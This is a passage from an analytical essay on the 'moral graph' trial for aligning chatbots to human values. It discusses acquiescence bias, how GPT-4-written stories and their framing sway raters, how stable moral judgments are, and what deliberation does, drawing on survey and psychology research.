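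For evidence, the team queried a database for cases in which a Republican had voted for value A, a Democrat had voted for value B, and each had judged a third value, C, wiser than their own. This can show that such cases exist, but not how often people judged another value wiser than their own when asked. Suppose five Republicans judge the move from A to C, five Democrats judge the move from B to C, and all ten decide by tossing a coin. The query would still find a match about 94% of the time, because it needs only one yes from each party.

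The agreement may not have resolved much disagreement either. The institute describes the values that Republicans and Democrats expressed as only "slightly different", and the interview was designed to replace partisan slogans with values that more people could share. Two people can disagree about abortion and still want a frightened young woman to have someone wise to talk to. This kind of agreement helps a company decide how a chatbot should respond, but it doesn't show that either person gave up a value that divided them.

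The edges the team discarded are better evidence. If Republicans and Democrats had regularly disagreed about which of two values was wiser, many edges would have drawn substantial votes in both directions. The team dropped only 2 of 71 candidate edges for that reason, and it did not select edges for cross-party support. A consistent partisan split is therefore unlikely, though members of both parties could also have agreed because they were equally polite about the same stories.

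The team could take all the cases where both parties judged a move to a third value, C, and report how often a majority of each party approved it. New raters from both parties could then judge the moves back, from C to A and from C to B. If majorities approved those moves too, the parties would have agreed about the stories without agreeing on which value was wiser.

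## Yes-saying and the reversed transition

If most raters approve the move from discipline to curiosity, and most also approve the move back, some of them may just be saying yes. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and suggest that people may do it because they are agreeable by temperament, defer to whoever is asking, or don't know the answer. The last explanation is the most worrying for moral graphs, because few people have a settled view on whether a stranger in a short story became wiser.

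### How common it is

The usual way to measure acquiescence is to ask some respondents whether a statement is true and others whether its opposite is true. The share who say yes to the statement should match the share who say no to its opposite. If the first share is larger, the excess is acquiescence.

In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025), Hill and Roberts ran this test on 53 questions in the United States and China. On all but one question, more people appeared to hold the belief when they could express it by saying yes. For example, 64% appeared to believe that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election when the question had its original wording, but only 22% did when the wording was reversed.

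Most gaps were much smaller. The average gap across the questions about the 2016 election was about 15 percentage points. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a replication with fieldwork in August 2025, found an average of about 12 points among 2,193 people on the platform that Hill and Roberts had used for those questions. The average was about 5 points among 3,036 people from a better-vetted panel.

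A coding error prompted the replication. Hill and Roberts had originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, but 14 respondents with a nonsensical code for education had produced that result. Without them, people who claimed postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most. The replication found the same pattern on the original platform but not on the better panel, which suggests that careless or dishonest respondents produced it. Screening out people who failed attention checks weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

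Acquiescence therefore depends a great deal on who is answering. The moral graph trial recruited through Prolific, which neither study used, and its participants judged stories rather than factual claims. An average of 5 to 15 points is only a reasonable first guess for the trial.

### A model of yes-saying

A simple model shows what this does to a moral graph. Let A be discipline and B be curiosity. A share *a* of raters always says yes. Among the rest, a share *w* thinks B is wiser, a share *v* thinks A is wiser, and anyone left over thinks neither is. The share of yes votes for the forward move, from A to B, is then

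F = a + (1 − a)w

and the share for the reversed transition, from B to A, is

R = a + (1 − a)v.

The difference is F − R = (1 − a)(w − v). The habitual yes-sayers add the same amount to both directions, so their effect cancels out and the sign of F − R depends only on what the other raters think. The table shows three invented cases.

| Always say yes (a) | Others who think B wiser (w) | Others who think A wiser (v) | Yes to A→B (F) | Yes to B→A (R) |
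|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 73% | 19% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 58% | 58% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 52% | 70% |

In the first case, curiosity wins a majority and discipline does not, which is the correct result. In the second, the raters who are judging are evenly divided, yet both directions get 58%, so a majority rule would draw whichever edge the researchers asked about. The third case is worse because the raters who are judging favour discipline by five to two, yet researchers who asked only about the forward move would still draw an edge to curiosity.

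The forward move wins a majority only if *w* exceeds (0.5 − a)/(1 − a). If 5% of raters always say yes, 47% of the others must think B wiser. If 15% always say yes, that threshold falls to 41%. Acquiescence at the average levels in these surveys would therefore tip only close votes. But if 40% always say yes, about the size of the gap on the FBI question, 17% of the others would be enough.

The same two votes can be used to estimate *a*. If every other rater thinks one value or the other is wiser, then w + v = 1 and a = F + R − 1. In the second case, this formula gives 16% instead of the true 40%, because many of the remaining raters think neither value is wiser. The formula therefore gives a minimum for *a*, provided nobody sincerely approves both moves.

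Some people might approve both stories after thinking about them, however. A harsh father who discovers curiosity and an indulgent one who discovers discipline could both have learned something. The formula would still count a rater who reasons this way as a yes-sayer. She is also using "wiser" in a different sense from Klingefjord and colleagues, whose definition requires the new value to make the old one unnecessary. Two values can't each do that to the other in the same context. Her two yeses give no reason to draw the arrow one way rather than the other, whether they come from thought or habit.

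### Which direction the trial asked about

In Klingefjord and colleagues' trial, the software paired the values and chose the direction of each transition, and GPT-4 then described each one as a gain in wisdom. The Meaning Alignment Institute had planned this in its August 2023 design document. Participants would be asked about another value only if the software found one that might be "more comprehensive" than their own.

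Neither the 2024 paper nor the October 2023 report describes showing raters a pair in both directions. The report does call the two edges the team dropped "bidirectional", which could mean that raters saw some pairs both ways, or just that they disagreed about which way the arrow should point.

The answer options help to decide between these readings. The paper gives only yes, no and not sure. A no does not imply that the old value was wiser, so with those options the team would have needed reversed stories to find disagreements about direction. The Meaning Alignment Institute's report also lists "a decrease" in wisdom as a possible answer, which would have revealed such disagreements from a single story. The simplest reading is that raters had four answers and saw each pair in one direction. The institute refers readers to the project's public code for more detail.

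If that reading is right, a crowd of yes-sayers would have approved whatever order GPT-4 proposed. The arrows would then show which values GPT-4 ranked as wiser, and the 500 Americans would only appear to have endorsed that ranking.

### Filters that look for disagreement

The team discarded edges if a substantial minority wanted them reversed or if the answers were widely scattered. Both filters rely on disagreement, so they can miss acquiescence, which looks like agreement. In the second case in the table, if raters who favour discipline answer "a decrease" and those who favour neither value answer "unrelated", the split without yes-sayers would be 30% increase, 30% decrease and 40% unrelated, and the edge should fail. With 40% yes-sayers, the split becomes 58% increase, 18% decrease and 24% unrelated. There is less opposition and the answers are less spread out, so the edge is more likely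 to survive. The report doesn't give the cut-off for a "substantial minority", so it is unclear whether 18% would have been enough to discard the edge.

If everyone said yes to everything, no edge would fail either test. The team found that only 2 of 71 candidate edges failed over direction. We would expect so few failures from a crowd that agrees about wisdom, but also from one that says yes to whatever it reads.

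The existing votes could still help, because each participant judged three stories. Suppose 70% of all answers were yes. If every rater had the same 70% chance of approving each story, about 34% would approve all three. If 40% of raters always said yes and the rest approved half the stories, the overall rate would still be 70%, but nearly 48% would approve all three. With 500 participants, that difference would be easy to see. But some raters may have been given three good stories or may be easier to persuade, so a high figure would justify running a better test but wouldn't prove acquiescence.

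### 38.2% and 38.3%

Participants in the trial also marked values cards as wise for their scenario about as often when the cards were written for other scenarios (38.3%) as when they were written for their own (38.2%). This might seem to show that participants approved cards indiscriminately.

Klingefjord and colleagues reasoned that if the cards did not generalise, people would select only those from their own scenario. The equal rates are evidence against the extreme possibility that the cards don't generalise at all, and many values may well apply across scenarios. For example, listening carefully to a frightened person is useful advice whether she is pregnant or has a son who won't do his homework.

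But each participant saw only six cards, which the software had picked partly for their similarity to her own value. Someone talking about faith and abortion would probably not have seen a card about how to describe the rioters' weapons. The equal rates therefore apply to cards from other scenarios that resembled the participant's own value, and are weak evidence of how a typical card would do in another scenario.

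Participants approved only 38% of the cards, or between two and three out of six, so they were choosing somehow, even if a card's original scenario made no difference. They may have chosen the cards that sounded kindest. Ticking cards also differs from answering yes or no, because someone who wants to finish quickly can tick one card and move on. A lazy participant might therefore approve too little here and too much in the story task.

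Researchers could distinguish general values from indiscriminate approval by adding a few randomly chosen cards from other scenarios, including some that plainly don't fit. If participants also picked the ill-fitting cards 38% of the time, their choices would be weak evidence of what is wise in the scenario. If they rejected those cards and still picked the others as often as before, the claim that the values generalise would be much stronger. The trial's records might already show whether people discriminated between cards at all, because the software tracked how many votes each card received per showing.

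### Remedies and their costs

Reversed stories are the most direct test of acquiescence in a wisdom judgment. Researchers would randomly assign each rater to one direction of a pair and compare F with R. The main difficulty is getting enough votes. Even with 50 votes in each direction, the margin of error on F − R is about 20 points, and the trial averaged at most 15 votes per edge in total. Estimating average acquiescence across the whole graph takes far fewer votes per edge. If the trial had split its roughly 1,500 votes evenly between the two directions, it could have estimated the average of F + R to within about five points.

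Reversing a question can also change what it measures. *Predictors and prevalence of support for white nationalism in the United States* reports an experiment in which reversing a question raised estimated support by nine points. Acquiescence would have lowered the estimate, so the new wording must have had some other effect. According to *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, mixing positive and negative statements in a self-esteem scale produced variation due to the direction of the wording rather than to self-esteem. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for test designers, recommends using reversed items sparingly and warns that adding "not" is especially confusing.

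A reversed transition changes the story instead of the question, so the question doesn't need a "not". But GPT-4 has to write a second story, and its case for giving up curiosity may be weaker than its case for adopting it. F − R would then reflect both the raters' view of the values and the difference in quality between the two stories.

A forced choice removes the option of saying yes. Raters could read about two parents, one who moved from discipline to curiosity and one who moved the other way, and say which became wiser. This format might also reduce any influence of one story on the next when a rater judges three stories about similar values. In the experiment in *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, answering a standard question about a conspiracy theory made people more likely to endorse it later, but choosing between a conspiratorial and an ordinary explanation did not.

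The comparison doubles the reading per judgment, in a task that already took the median participant 15 minutes. It also encourages raters to pick the value they prefer, which the wording of the original question was meant to prevent. Raters who think neither parent became wiser have to invent an opinion.

A "neither" option solves that last problem, and "both" could be offered beside it for raters who think each parent learned something. Without these options, a tie between two good values can look like a weak preference for one of them. But the options also let raters avoid thinking about the question, and they leave fewer votes to settle the direction. Giving raters an easy way to avoid choosing doesn't necessarily reduce acquiescence either. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found some evidence, on its better panel, that the wording mattered most when respondents could answer "Not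 sure". Raters in the trial also had that option, so it offers little reassurance that they weren't acquiescing.

When raters see two stories side by side, the order matters, because someone who isn't thinking may always pick the first. Researchers can put each story first for half the raters, which splits those careless votes equally between the two values. This takes almost no extra effort. But the careless votes stay in the data, and they still make a real difference between the values look smaller than it is.

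Decoy transitions are stories that nobody should approve. For example, a parent might move from Igniting Curiosity to letting the boy do whatever causes the least trouble, and claim that this is what curiosity meant all along. Surveys already use similar questions. In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, 11.9% of respondents in one sample said they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", which is not a word, and 5.8% reported having had a fatal heart attack. People who gave these impossible answers were also more likely to report ingesting cleaning products, so researchers can use decoys to identify other survey answers they should distrust.

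In a trial where each person rates three stories, one decoy per person would use up a third of the votes. Absurd decoys can also miss polite raters who approve any reasonable story but reject a ridiculous one, so some decoys should be merely pointless, such as a move between two unrelated values. If everyone who fails is removed, the remaining raters might no longer match the national population by age, sex and politics, so it would be safer to report the graph both with and without those who failed.

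Whichever of these checks a project can run, reversed stories would let it replace the majority rule with one that draws an edge only where F is clearly higher than R, whether or not either reaches 50%. This would remove the edge in the tied case, where both directions got 58%. It would also keep some edges that a majority rule loses. If 45% of raters approve the move to curiosity, 10% approve the move back and the rest are unsure, the forward move lacks a majority, but most raters with an opinion favor that direction.

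## How good writing and framing sway the judgment

If GPT-4 writes one story in a reversed pair better than the other, the difference in votes partly reflects the quality of the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues print one story from their trial with the prompts that led to it, and the story contains much more than the two values.

### From discipline to astronomy

In the chain of prompts, GPT-4 first had to say what both values were really about. It answered achievement and personal growth. It then had to say what was clarified about the old value, which presupposes that something was. Next it went through items on the old card and explained how each one changed. For the sense of achievement from disciplined actions, it wrote that following one's curiosity "can be even more fulfilling". None of the prompts required it to describe what the person lost or what curiosity can't do.

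GPT-4 then turned these answers into a first-person story of just over a hundred words. The narrator used to believe in discipline and pushed himself to stick to routines, but often felt "exhausted and uninspired". One day he chatted with a friend about astronomy, which interested them both, and then spent hours reading about it without forcing himself. He concluded that curiosity leads to growth and achievement more enjoyably and sustainably.

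The discipline card doesn't mention exhaustion. GPT-4 added the misery, a happy ending, and a narrator who has tried both values and recommends the new one. The detail about eyes lighting up comes from the curiosity card, so the story shows the new value in practice but gives only complaints about the old one.

The story also departs from the scenario, which was about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. Its narrator seems to be an adult with a hobby. A rater could sincerely agree that this person became wiser and still think the boy needs a routine, but her vote would count towards an arrow used to determine how a chatbot advises parents when motivation is an issue.

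It is easy to write the opposite story, in which the narrator used to follow whatever interested him. He bought a telescope, half-read three books on astronomy and gave up by spring, feeling scattered and a little ashamed. Then a friend took him to a club that logged observations every Tuesday, whether or not anyone felt like it. After a year he knew his way around the sky, and he realised that discipline had given him the growth he had wanted from curiosity. GPT-4's answer about what both values were really about would fit this story just as well.

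Klingefjord and colleagues list the model's influence on the stories as a limitation of their method. They suggest that real changes of value from users' chats might one day replace the generated stories. The hardship in the stories would then be real rather than invented. But people who volunteer such stories are probably glad they changed, and some write better than others. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, which describes the same kind of interview and values cards, mentions a check against "a value that just sounds good". That check applies to the cards, and the published account of the trial describes no similar check on the stories.

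The Meaning Alignment Institute came close to naming this problem in its October 2023 report. It hoped that a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows to the graph for people to check. It wrote that the AI's moral reasoning must first be "hard to counterfeit", so that the AI can't produce good-sounding reasoning for whatever transition it likes. People must also still be able to check the reasoning, and a long series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. The institute discussed counterfeiting as a problem for future systems, but it already mattered in 2023 because GPT-4 wrote every story the raters saw.

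### What wording alone can do

Wording can change what people believe even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) showed people unfamiliar sayings either in their original rhyming form, such as "Woes unite foes", or without the rhyme, as in "Woes unite enemies". People found the two versions equally comprehensible but judged the rhyming ones more accurate. PsyPost's *Expressions such as "all for one, one for all"* describes a similar result for phrases that repeat their words in reverse order. The usual explanation, called fluency, is that people take in a neat sentence easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

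Warning people about style seems to reduce its influence. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to distinguish a saying's poetry from its meaning. A moral graph project could give raters a similar warning in one sentence. But these experiments probably exaggerate how much style can sway a considered moral judgment, because a three-word saying gives readers little to judge except its sound.

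Experiments on moral questions are more relevant. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options by either their good outcomes or their bad ones. The best-known example involves a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants favoured it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under it.

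In experiments that showed each participant one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. An effect of that size would raise the share of raters who approve a transition from 50% to about 59%, or from 42% to just over half.

That figure is only a rough guide to the effect of a transition story. About 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or a variation on it, and the results varied widely. McDonald and colleagues also excluded experiments that changed the facts of the case. A transition story changes them by adding the narrator's exhaustion and recovery, so it could easily sway people more than a switch from "saved" to "die".

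### How people rate moral reasoning by AI

People tend to think highly of the moral prose that language models write. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without saying who had written them. Participants rated the evaluations by GPT-4, which also wrote the stories in the moral graph trial, as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those by humans. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes the high ratings to style and points out that the human writers were undergraduates.

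In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred participants rated the advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced.

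The participants may have been right that GPT-4o gave better advice. But its answers differed from Appiah's in both content and style, so the ratings can't show which difference people liked. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers tried to separate content from style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. A moral graph needs similar matching, but between the two directions of a move.

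Raters' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect their ratings. In *A moral Turing test*, participants were less likely to agree with a moral judgment if they believed an AI had produced it, whether or not one had. Raters who guess that a model wrote the story may therefore rate it lower, so all raters should get the same information about its author.

### Following advice without weighing the reasons

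A text can earn high ratings without changing anybody's mind, and the reverse can happen too. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 663 people in Britain responded to an everyday dilemma before and after reading advice attributed to a chatbot. In one dilemma, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. The advice always favoured the selfish choice. One group read good reasons for it, and another read a recommendation that restated the dilemma but gave no reasons. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

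The recommendation alone moved answers about seven points in the selfish direction, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding good reasons made no detectable difference to this shift, although participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy. Absurd reasons moved answers about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice as long as it seems good enough. They add that Krügel and colleagues (2026) also found that a short justification made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

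The narrator of every transition story endorses the new value, which is something like a recommendation. If raters defer to narrators as these participants deferred to the chatbot, polished prose may matter less than it seems, and a dull story in favour of discipline would get about as many votes as a moving one. Approval of a dull story would then no longer prove that raters habitually say yes. Researchers could use an absurd story to distinguish deference from habitual agreement, since only people who always say yes would approve it.

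The result may not carry over, though. Everyone can see why you might prefer $300 to $200, and the padding in the bare recommendation mentioned both sums, so participants in that group could have supplied the good reasons themselves. It is less obvious that curiosity might serve achievement better than discipline does, so raters may depend more on GPT-4 to explain it.

Reasons also affect whom people want to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisers for each. The first recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same decision but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite decision. Over eight dilemmas, participants chose the adviser that matched only their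 values 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31%, and the one that matched only their decision 29%.

A transition story works much like the contrary adviser when the rater holds the old value. The narrator starts out valuing discipline, appeals to the achievement that discipline was supposed to bring, and ends by recommending curiosity. If people enjoy being argued with on their own terms, they may judge such a story more favorably than its reasons justify.

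But people can want to consult an adviser without agreeing with it, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The contrary adviser's 40% is also less striking than it looks, because the other two advisers both recommended the decision that the person's values favoured. People who wanted agreement had to split their choices between those two, which together attracted 60%. The contrary adviser also lost its lead when participants considered which advisers to use for new tasks, such as drafting messages or acting on their behalf.

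### Swapping the stories

Researchers can find out how much the stories matter by varying the writing separately from the direction of the move. For each pair of values, they would prepare a plain story and a vivid one in each direction, four in all. The plain and vivid versions would describe the same events and give the same reasons, and independent readers would confirm that the two vivid stories are about equally well written. Some raters would see only the two values cards and a sentence saying that someone moved from one to the other.

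Even the bare cards should be edited into the same flat style. The Inspiring Discipline card mentions "strategies for instilling discipline", while the Igniting Curiosity card describes moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. A rater might prefer curiosity just because its card is better written.

The figures in this table are invented. They show the share of raters in each condition who say that the person became wiser.

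| What raters see | Discipline to curiosity | Curiosity to discipline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Plain story | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Vivid story | 72% | 62% | 67% |

Curiosity leads by 10 points in every row, which puts each direction 5 points above or below the row's average. Adding a plain story raises both directions by 5 points, and vivid writing raises them by another 12. The 72% therefore breaks down like this:

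72 = 50 (cards-only average) + 5 (value) + 5 (plain story) + 12 (vivid writing)

A trial that used only the vivid story in favour of curiosity would report 72% support, which is 22 points above an even split. The value itself would account for 5 of those points and the story for 17. The 5 points may still include other biases, such as raters' loyalty to their own values, but the writing no longer inflates them. Raters' tendency to say yes raises both columns, so most of its effect is in the 50% baseline.

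Poorly matched stories could reverse the result. If GPT-4 happened to write vividly for discipline and plainly for curiosity, discipline would get 62% and curiosity 60%, even though raters favour curiosity in every matched comparison.

Matching the stories is the hard part. One approach is to have the same language model rewrite both. Sourati and colleagues found, according to Nature Asia, that rewriting by language models reduced the variation in writing complexity by between 21% and 50% and kept the meaning very close to the original in 87% of cases. Someone would still have to check that each story kept its reasons. Researchers should also use several stories for each direction, because a single story may succeed through a lucky detail, such as a mention of astronomy, which plenty of people like.

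A larger experiment could vary the ending as well. The narrator might move to curiosity and feel no better, or the story might stop before showing whether the change helped. If support fell sharply without the happy ending, raters had been judging how things turned out for one fictional person.

### When being persuaded is evidence

Klingefjord and colleagues would object to treating everything the story adds as bias. They compare their stories to deliberative democracy, in which people learn from each other before they vote, and 70.3% of their participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. A parent who has never considered that routines might be wearing her son out can get the idea from a fictional narrator. Raters who see only the two cards may miss the point of the move, so their votes aren't necessarily more accurate.

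When a well-written story wins a majority, the vote is weaker evidence of wisdom if a story could easily have persuaded the same people of the opposite. Suppose such stories win a majority for 80% of genuine gains in wisdom and 20% of false ones. A win then multiplies the odds that a gain is genuine by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If they instead win a majority for 70% of false gains, a win multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1. Raters might feel that they had learned just as much in either case.

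In the table, the stories help both directions equally, so they aren't evidence of which value is wiser. If vivid stories had instead raised the move to curiosity from 55% to 80%, and the move to discipline only from 45% to 47%, curiosity's lead would have grown from 10 points to 33. One likely reason would be that curiosity has the better case, which raters could appreciate only after someone explained it.

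Another possibility is that GPT-4 is better at praising curiosity than discipline. To guard against this, researchers could ask people who believe in discipline to write or edit the story in its favor. They could also reduce each story to a list of its reasons. If the reasons persuaded people, the list should persuade them nearly as well.

Researchers would need about 700 votes in each cell to detect that stories help one direction 10 points more than the other, twice as many as they would need to detect a simple 10-point difference. Filling all six cells of the table would take about 4,200 votes. That is nearly three times as many as the trial with 500 Americans could have collected, but researchers could pool votes across many pairs of values.

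The same approach can test whether moral reasoning is hard to fake, without anyone having to know which values are wiser. Researchers would take 100 pairs of values and have a language model write the most convincing story it can for moving from each value to the other, making 200 stories. Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, only one direction in each pair can be a gain in wisdom, so at most 100 of the stories can describe a real gain. If 140 stories win a majority vote, at least 40 of those describe a false gain.

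The true number could be higher, because some pairs may involve no gain in either direction, and a false story may win where the true one loses. Other raters could judge the same 100 pairs as bare cards, to measure how many double wins occur without any story and are therefore due to yes-saying. The result would apply only to the model that wrote the stories, so a project that switched to a more capable writer would have to rerun the test.

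## Do endorsements survive reflection and discussion?

A rater who approved the move to curiosity because she liked GPT-4's story may change her mind once she forgets the story. If she approved because she saw why curiosity would help her son, she should still approve a month later, even after hearing from parents who believe in discipline. Philosophers call a view that survives this kind of examination a considered judgment.

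Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Most people would agree that tiredness and favouritism shouldn't determine the choice, so asking what the surgeon would decide if he were rested and informed holds him only to standards he already accepts.

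Researchers can test a judgment by asking the same question again and changing nothing else. People who answer differently the second time probably had no settled view. Researchers can also present a counter-argument, in which case changing one's answer is a fault only if the argument is bad. A third test is to have people who disagree discuss the question. They may then converge because they have heard better reasons or because they feel outnumbered.

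### Asking the same question again

If someone calls an act right one week and wrong the next, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one of her answers is mistaken. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often this happens. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, then repeated the questions about a week later with the characters' names changed. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. More than half the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

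Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection or discussion. People who had already changed a rating had about three times the odds of changing it in a third round as people who had not, whereas a reasoned change of mind should usually last. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings.

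Judgments about values may be no steadier than judgments about runaway trolleys. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that responses to dilemmas and to questionnaires about general moral statements were about equally stable.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from the 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

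These people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy questions, but departed from it 12–14% of the time on three hard ones (the paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18% across both studies). Only five people never changed an answer. If someone departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, any two of her answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

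The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and found that people wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal under those weights. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, at about 14 seconds compared with 9 on one of the hard questions.

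In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question. Across sessions, some relied more and more on a single feature of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or grown tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

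This much instability would matter for edges in a moral graph where the vote was close. Suppose 9 of 15 raters approve a transition, and each rater has a 14% chance of giving the opposite answer next time. The edge would then have about a one in five chance of losing its majority on a retest. If 12 of the 15 had approved, the chance would be about 1%.

But a retest can't detect bias that lasts. Someone who says yes to everything will say yes again next month, and a parent who favours her own value today will probably still favour it then.

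### Whether thinking harder helps

Even philosophers, the group one might most expect to overcome bias through reflection, judged the same choice differently depending on how it was worded. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. When a problem described the options by how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky one, compared with 32% when it described how many would be saved. Among the others, 83% and 43% did.

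The order of the questions also mattered. In one case, a person saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar towards one other person. In another, the person saves five by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. Among all participants, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the diversion came first, compared with 45% when the push came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took almost twice as long as the others, but framing and order influenced them just as much. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment were no less influenced. Asking raters whether they are sure of a judgment is therefore a poor substitute for retesting them. Later research has confirmed the order effects in philosophers,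 according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

Showing people their own inconsistencies makes their moral judgments more consistent than telling them to reflect does. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and rated the two cases differently 62% of the time. When everyone judged the cases again, inconsistency fell by 23% for people who saw the two cases on separate screens and by 38% for those who saw them side by side. A third group also saw their first answers and had to say whether those were consistent. Their inconsistency fell by 48%, but the difference between this group and the plain side-by-side group could be due to chance.

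Raters in a moral graph could likewise see a transition and its reverse on one screen, where anyone who had approved both would easily see the contradiction. Some would still leave it unresolved, as participants did with 30% of their inconsistent pairs. Others might resolve it by giving up the better of their two answers.

There is less evidence about counter-arguments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several studies in which people sometimes changed a moral belief after meeting a compelling argument against it. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat one of those studies, from 2012. The failure the entry describes concerned a different part of the study, in which participants solved tricky maths puzzles before judging dilemmas. It is evidence against puzzles as a way to make people reflect, but it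 doesn't show how well counter-arguments work.

### Talking to people who disagree

Deliberative polls test the effects of discussion on a larger scale. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together for moderated discussions with balanced briefing materials, and survey them again. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes one that brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions without joining the discussions.

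Large numbers of Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 proposals. On 20 of these, the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer together. Support shifted by as much as 40 percentage points among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals, and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

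Ten months later, the participants had moved much of the way back to their original views, and the remaining change seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues don't think this discredits what people concluded in Dallas. Participants had just weighed the competing arguments then, and had since forgotten many of them and returned to their usual friends and news. By the same reasoning, a parent who returns to discipline may have forgotten why curiosity seemed wiser. But Klingefjord and colleagues define a wiser value as one that makes the old value unnecessary, and a parent who keeps returning to discipline evidently still needs it.

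The results don't settle whether people followed the majority. More conservative participants tended to move left and more liberal ones tended to move right, which would happen if they learned from each other but also if they wanted to fit in. Participants as a whole moved right on the economy and left on the other four topics, so there was no overall drift in one political direction. Testing whether people followed the majority would require knowing which side had the majority in each discussion group at the start, and whether the group's members then moved towards that side.

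Software can now run such discussions. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) describes an online deliberative poll with nearly 1,000 participants in 104 groups and nearly 700 people in a control group. An AI-assisted moderator limited each turn to 45 seconds, encouraged quiet members to speak, and asked each group when it was ready to move on. Participants rated the moderator at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators. A moderator like this manages the conversation without taking a side, unlike a chatbot instructed to persuade.

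### Lasting influence and passing influence

People can also change their moral views for a long time without gaining any insight. Participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued against whichever side of the scale a participant had started on. After other cases, a different chatbot discussed neutral topics with them. The table shows average ratings for the 26 people whom the first chatbot pushed in opposite directions on different cases and who returned two weeks later.

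| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| No persuasion | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

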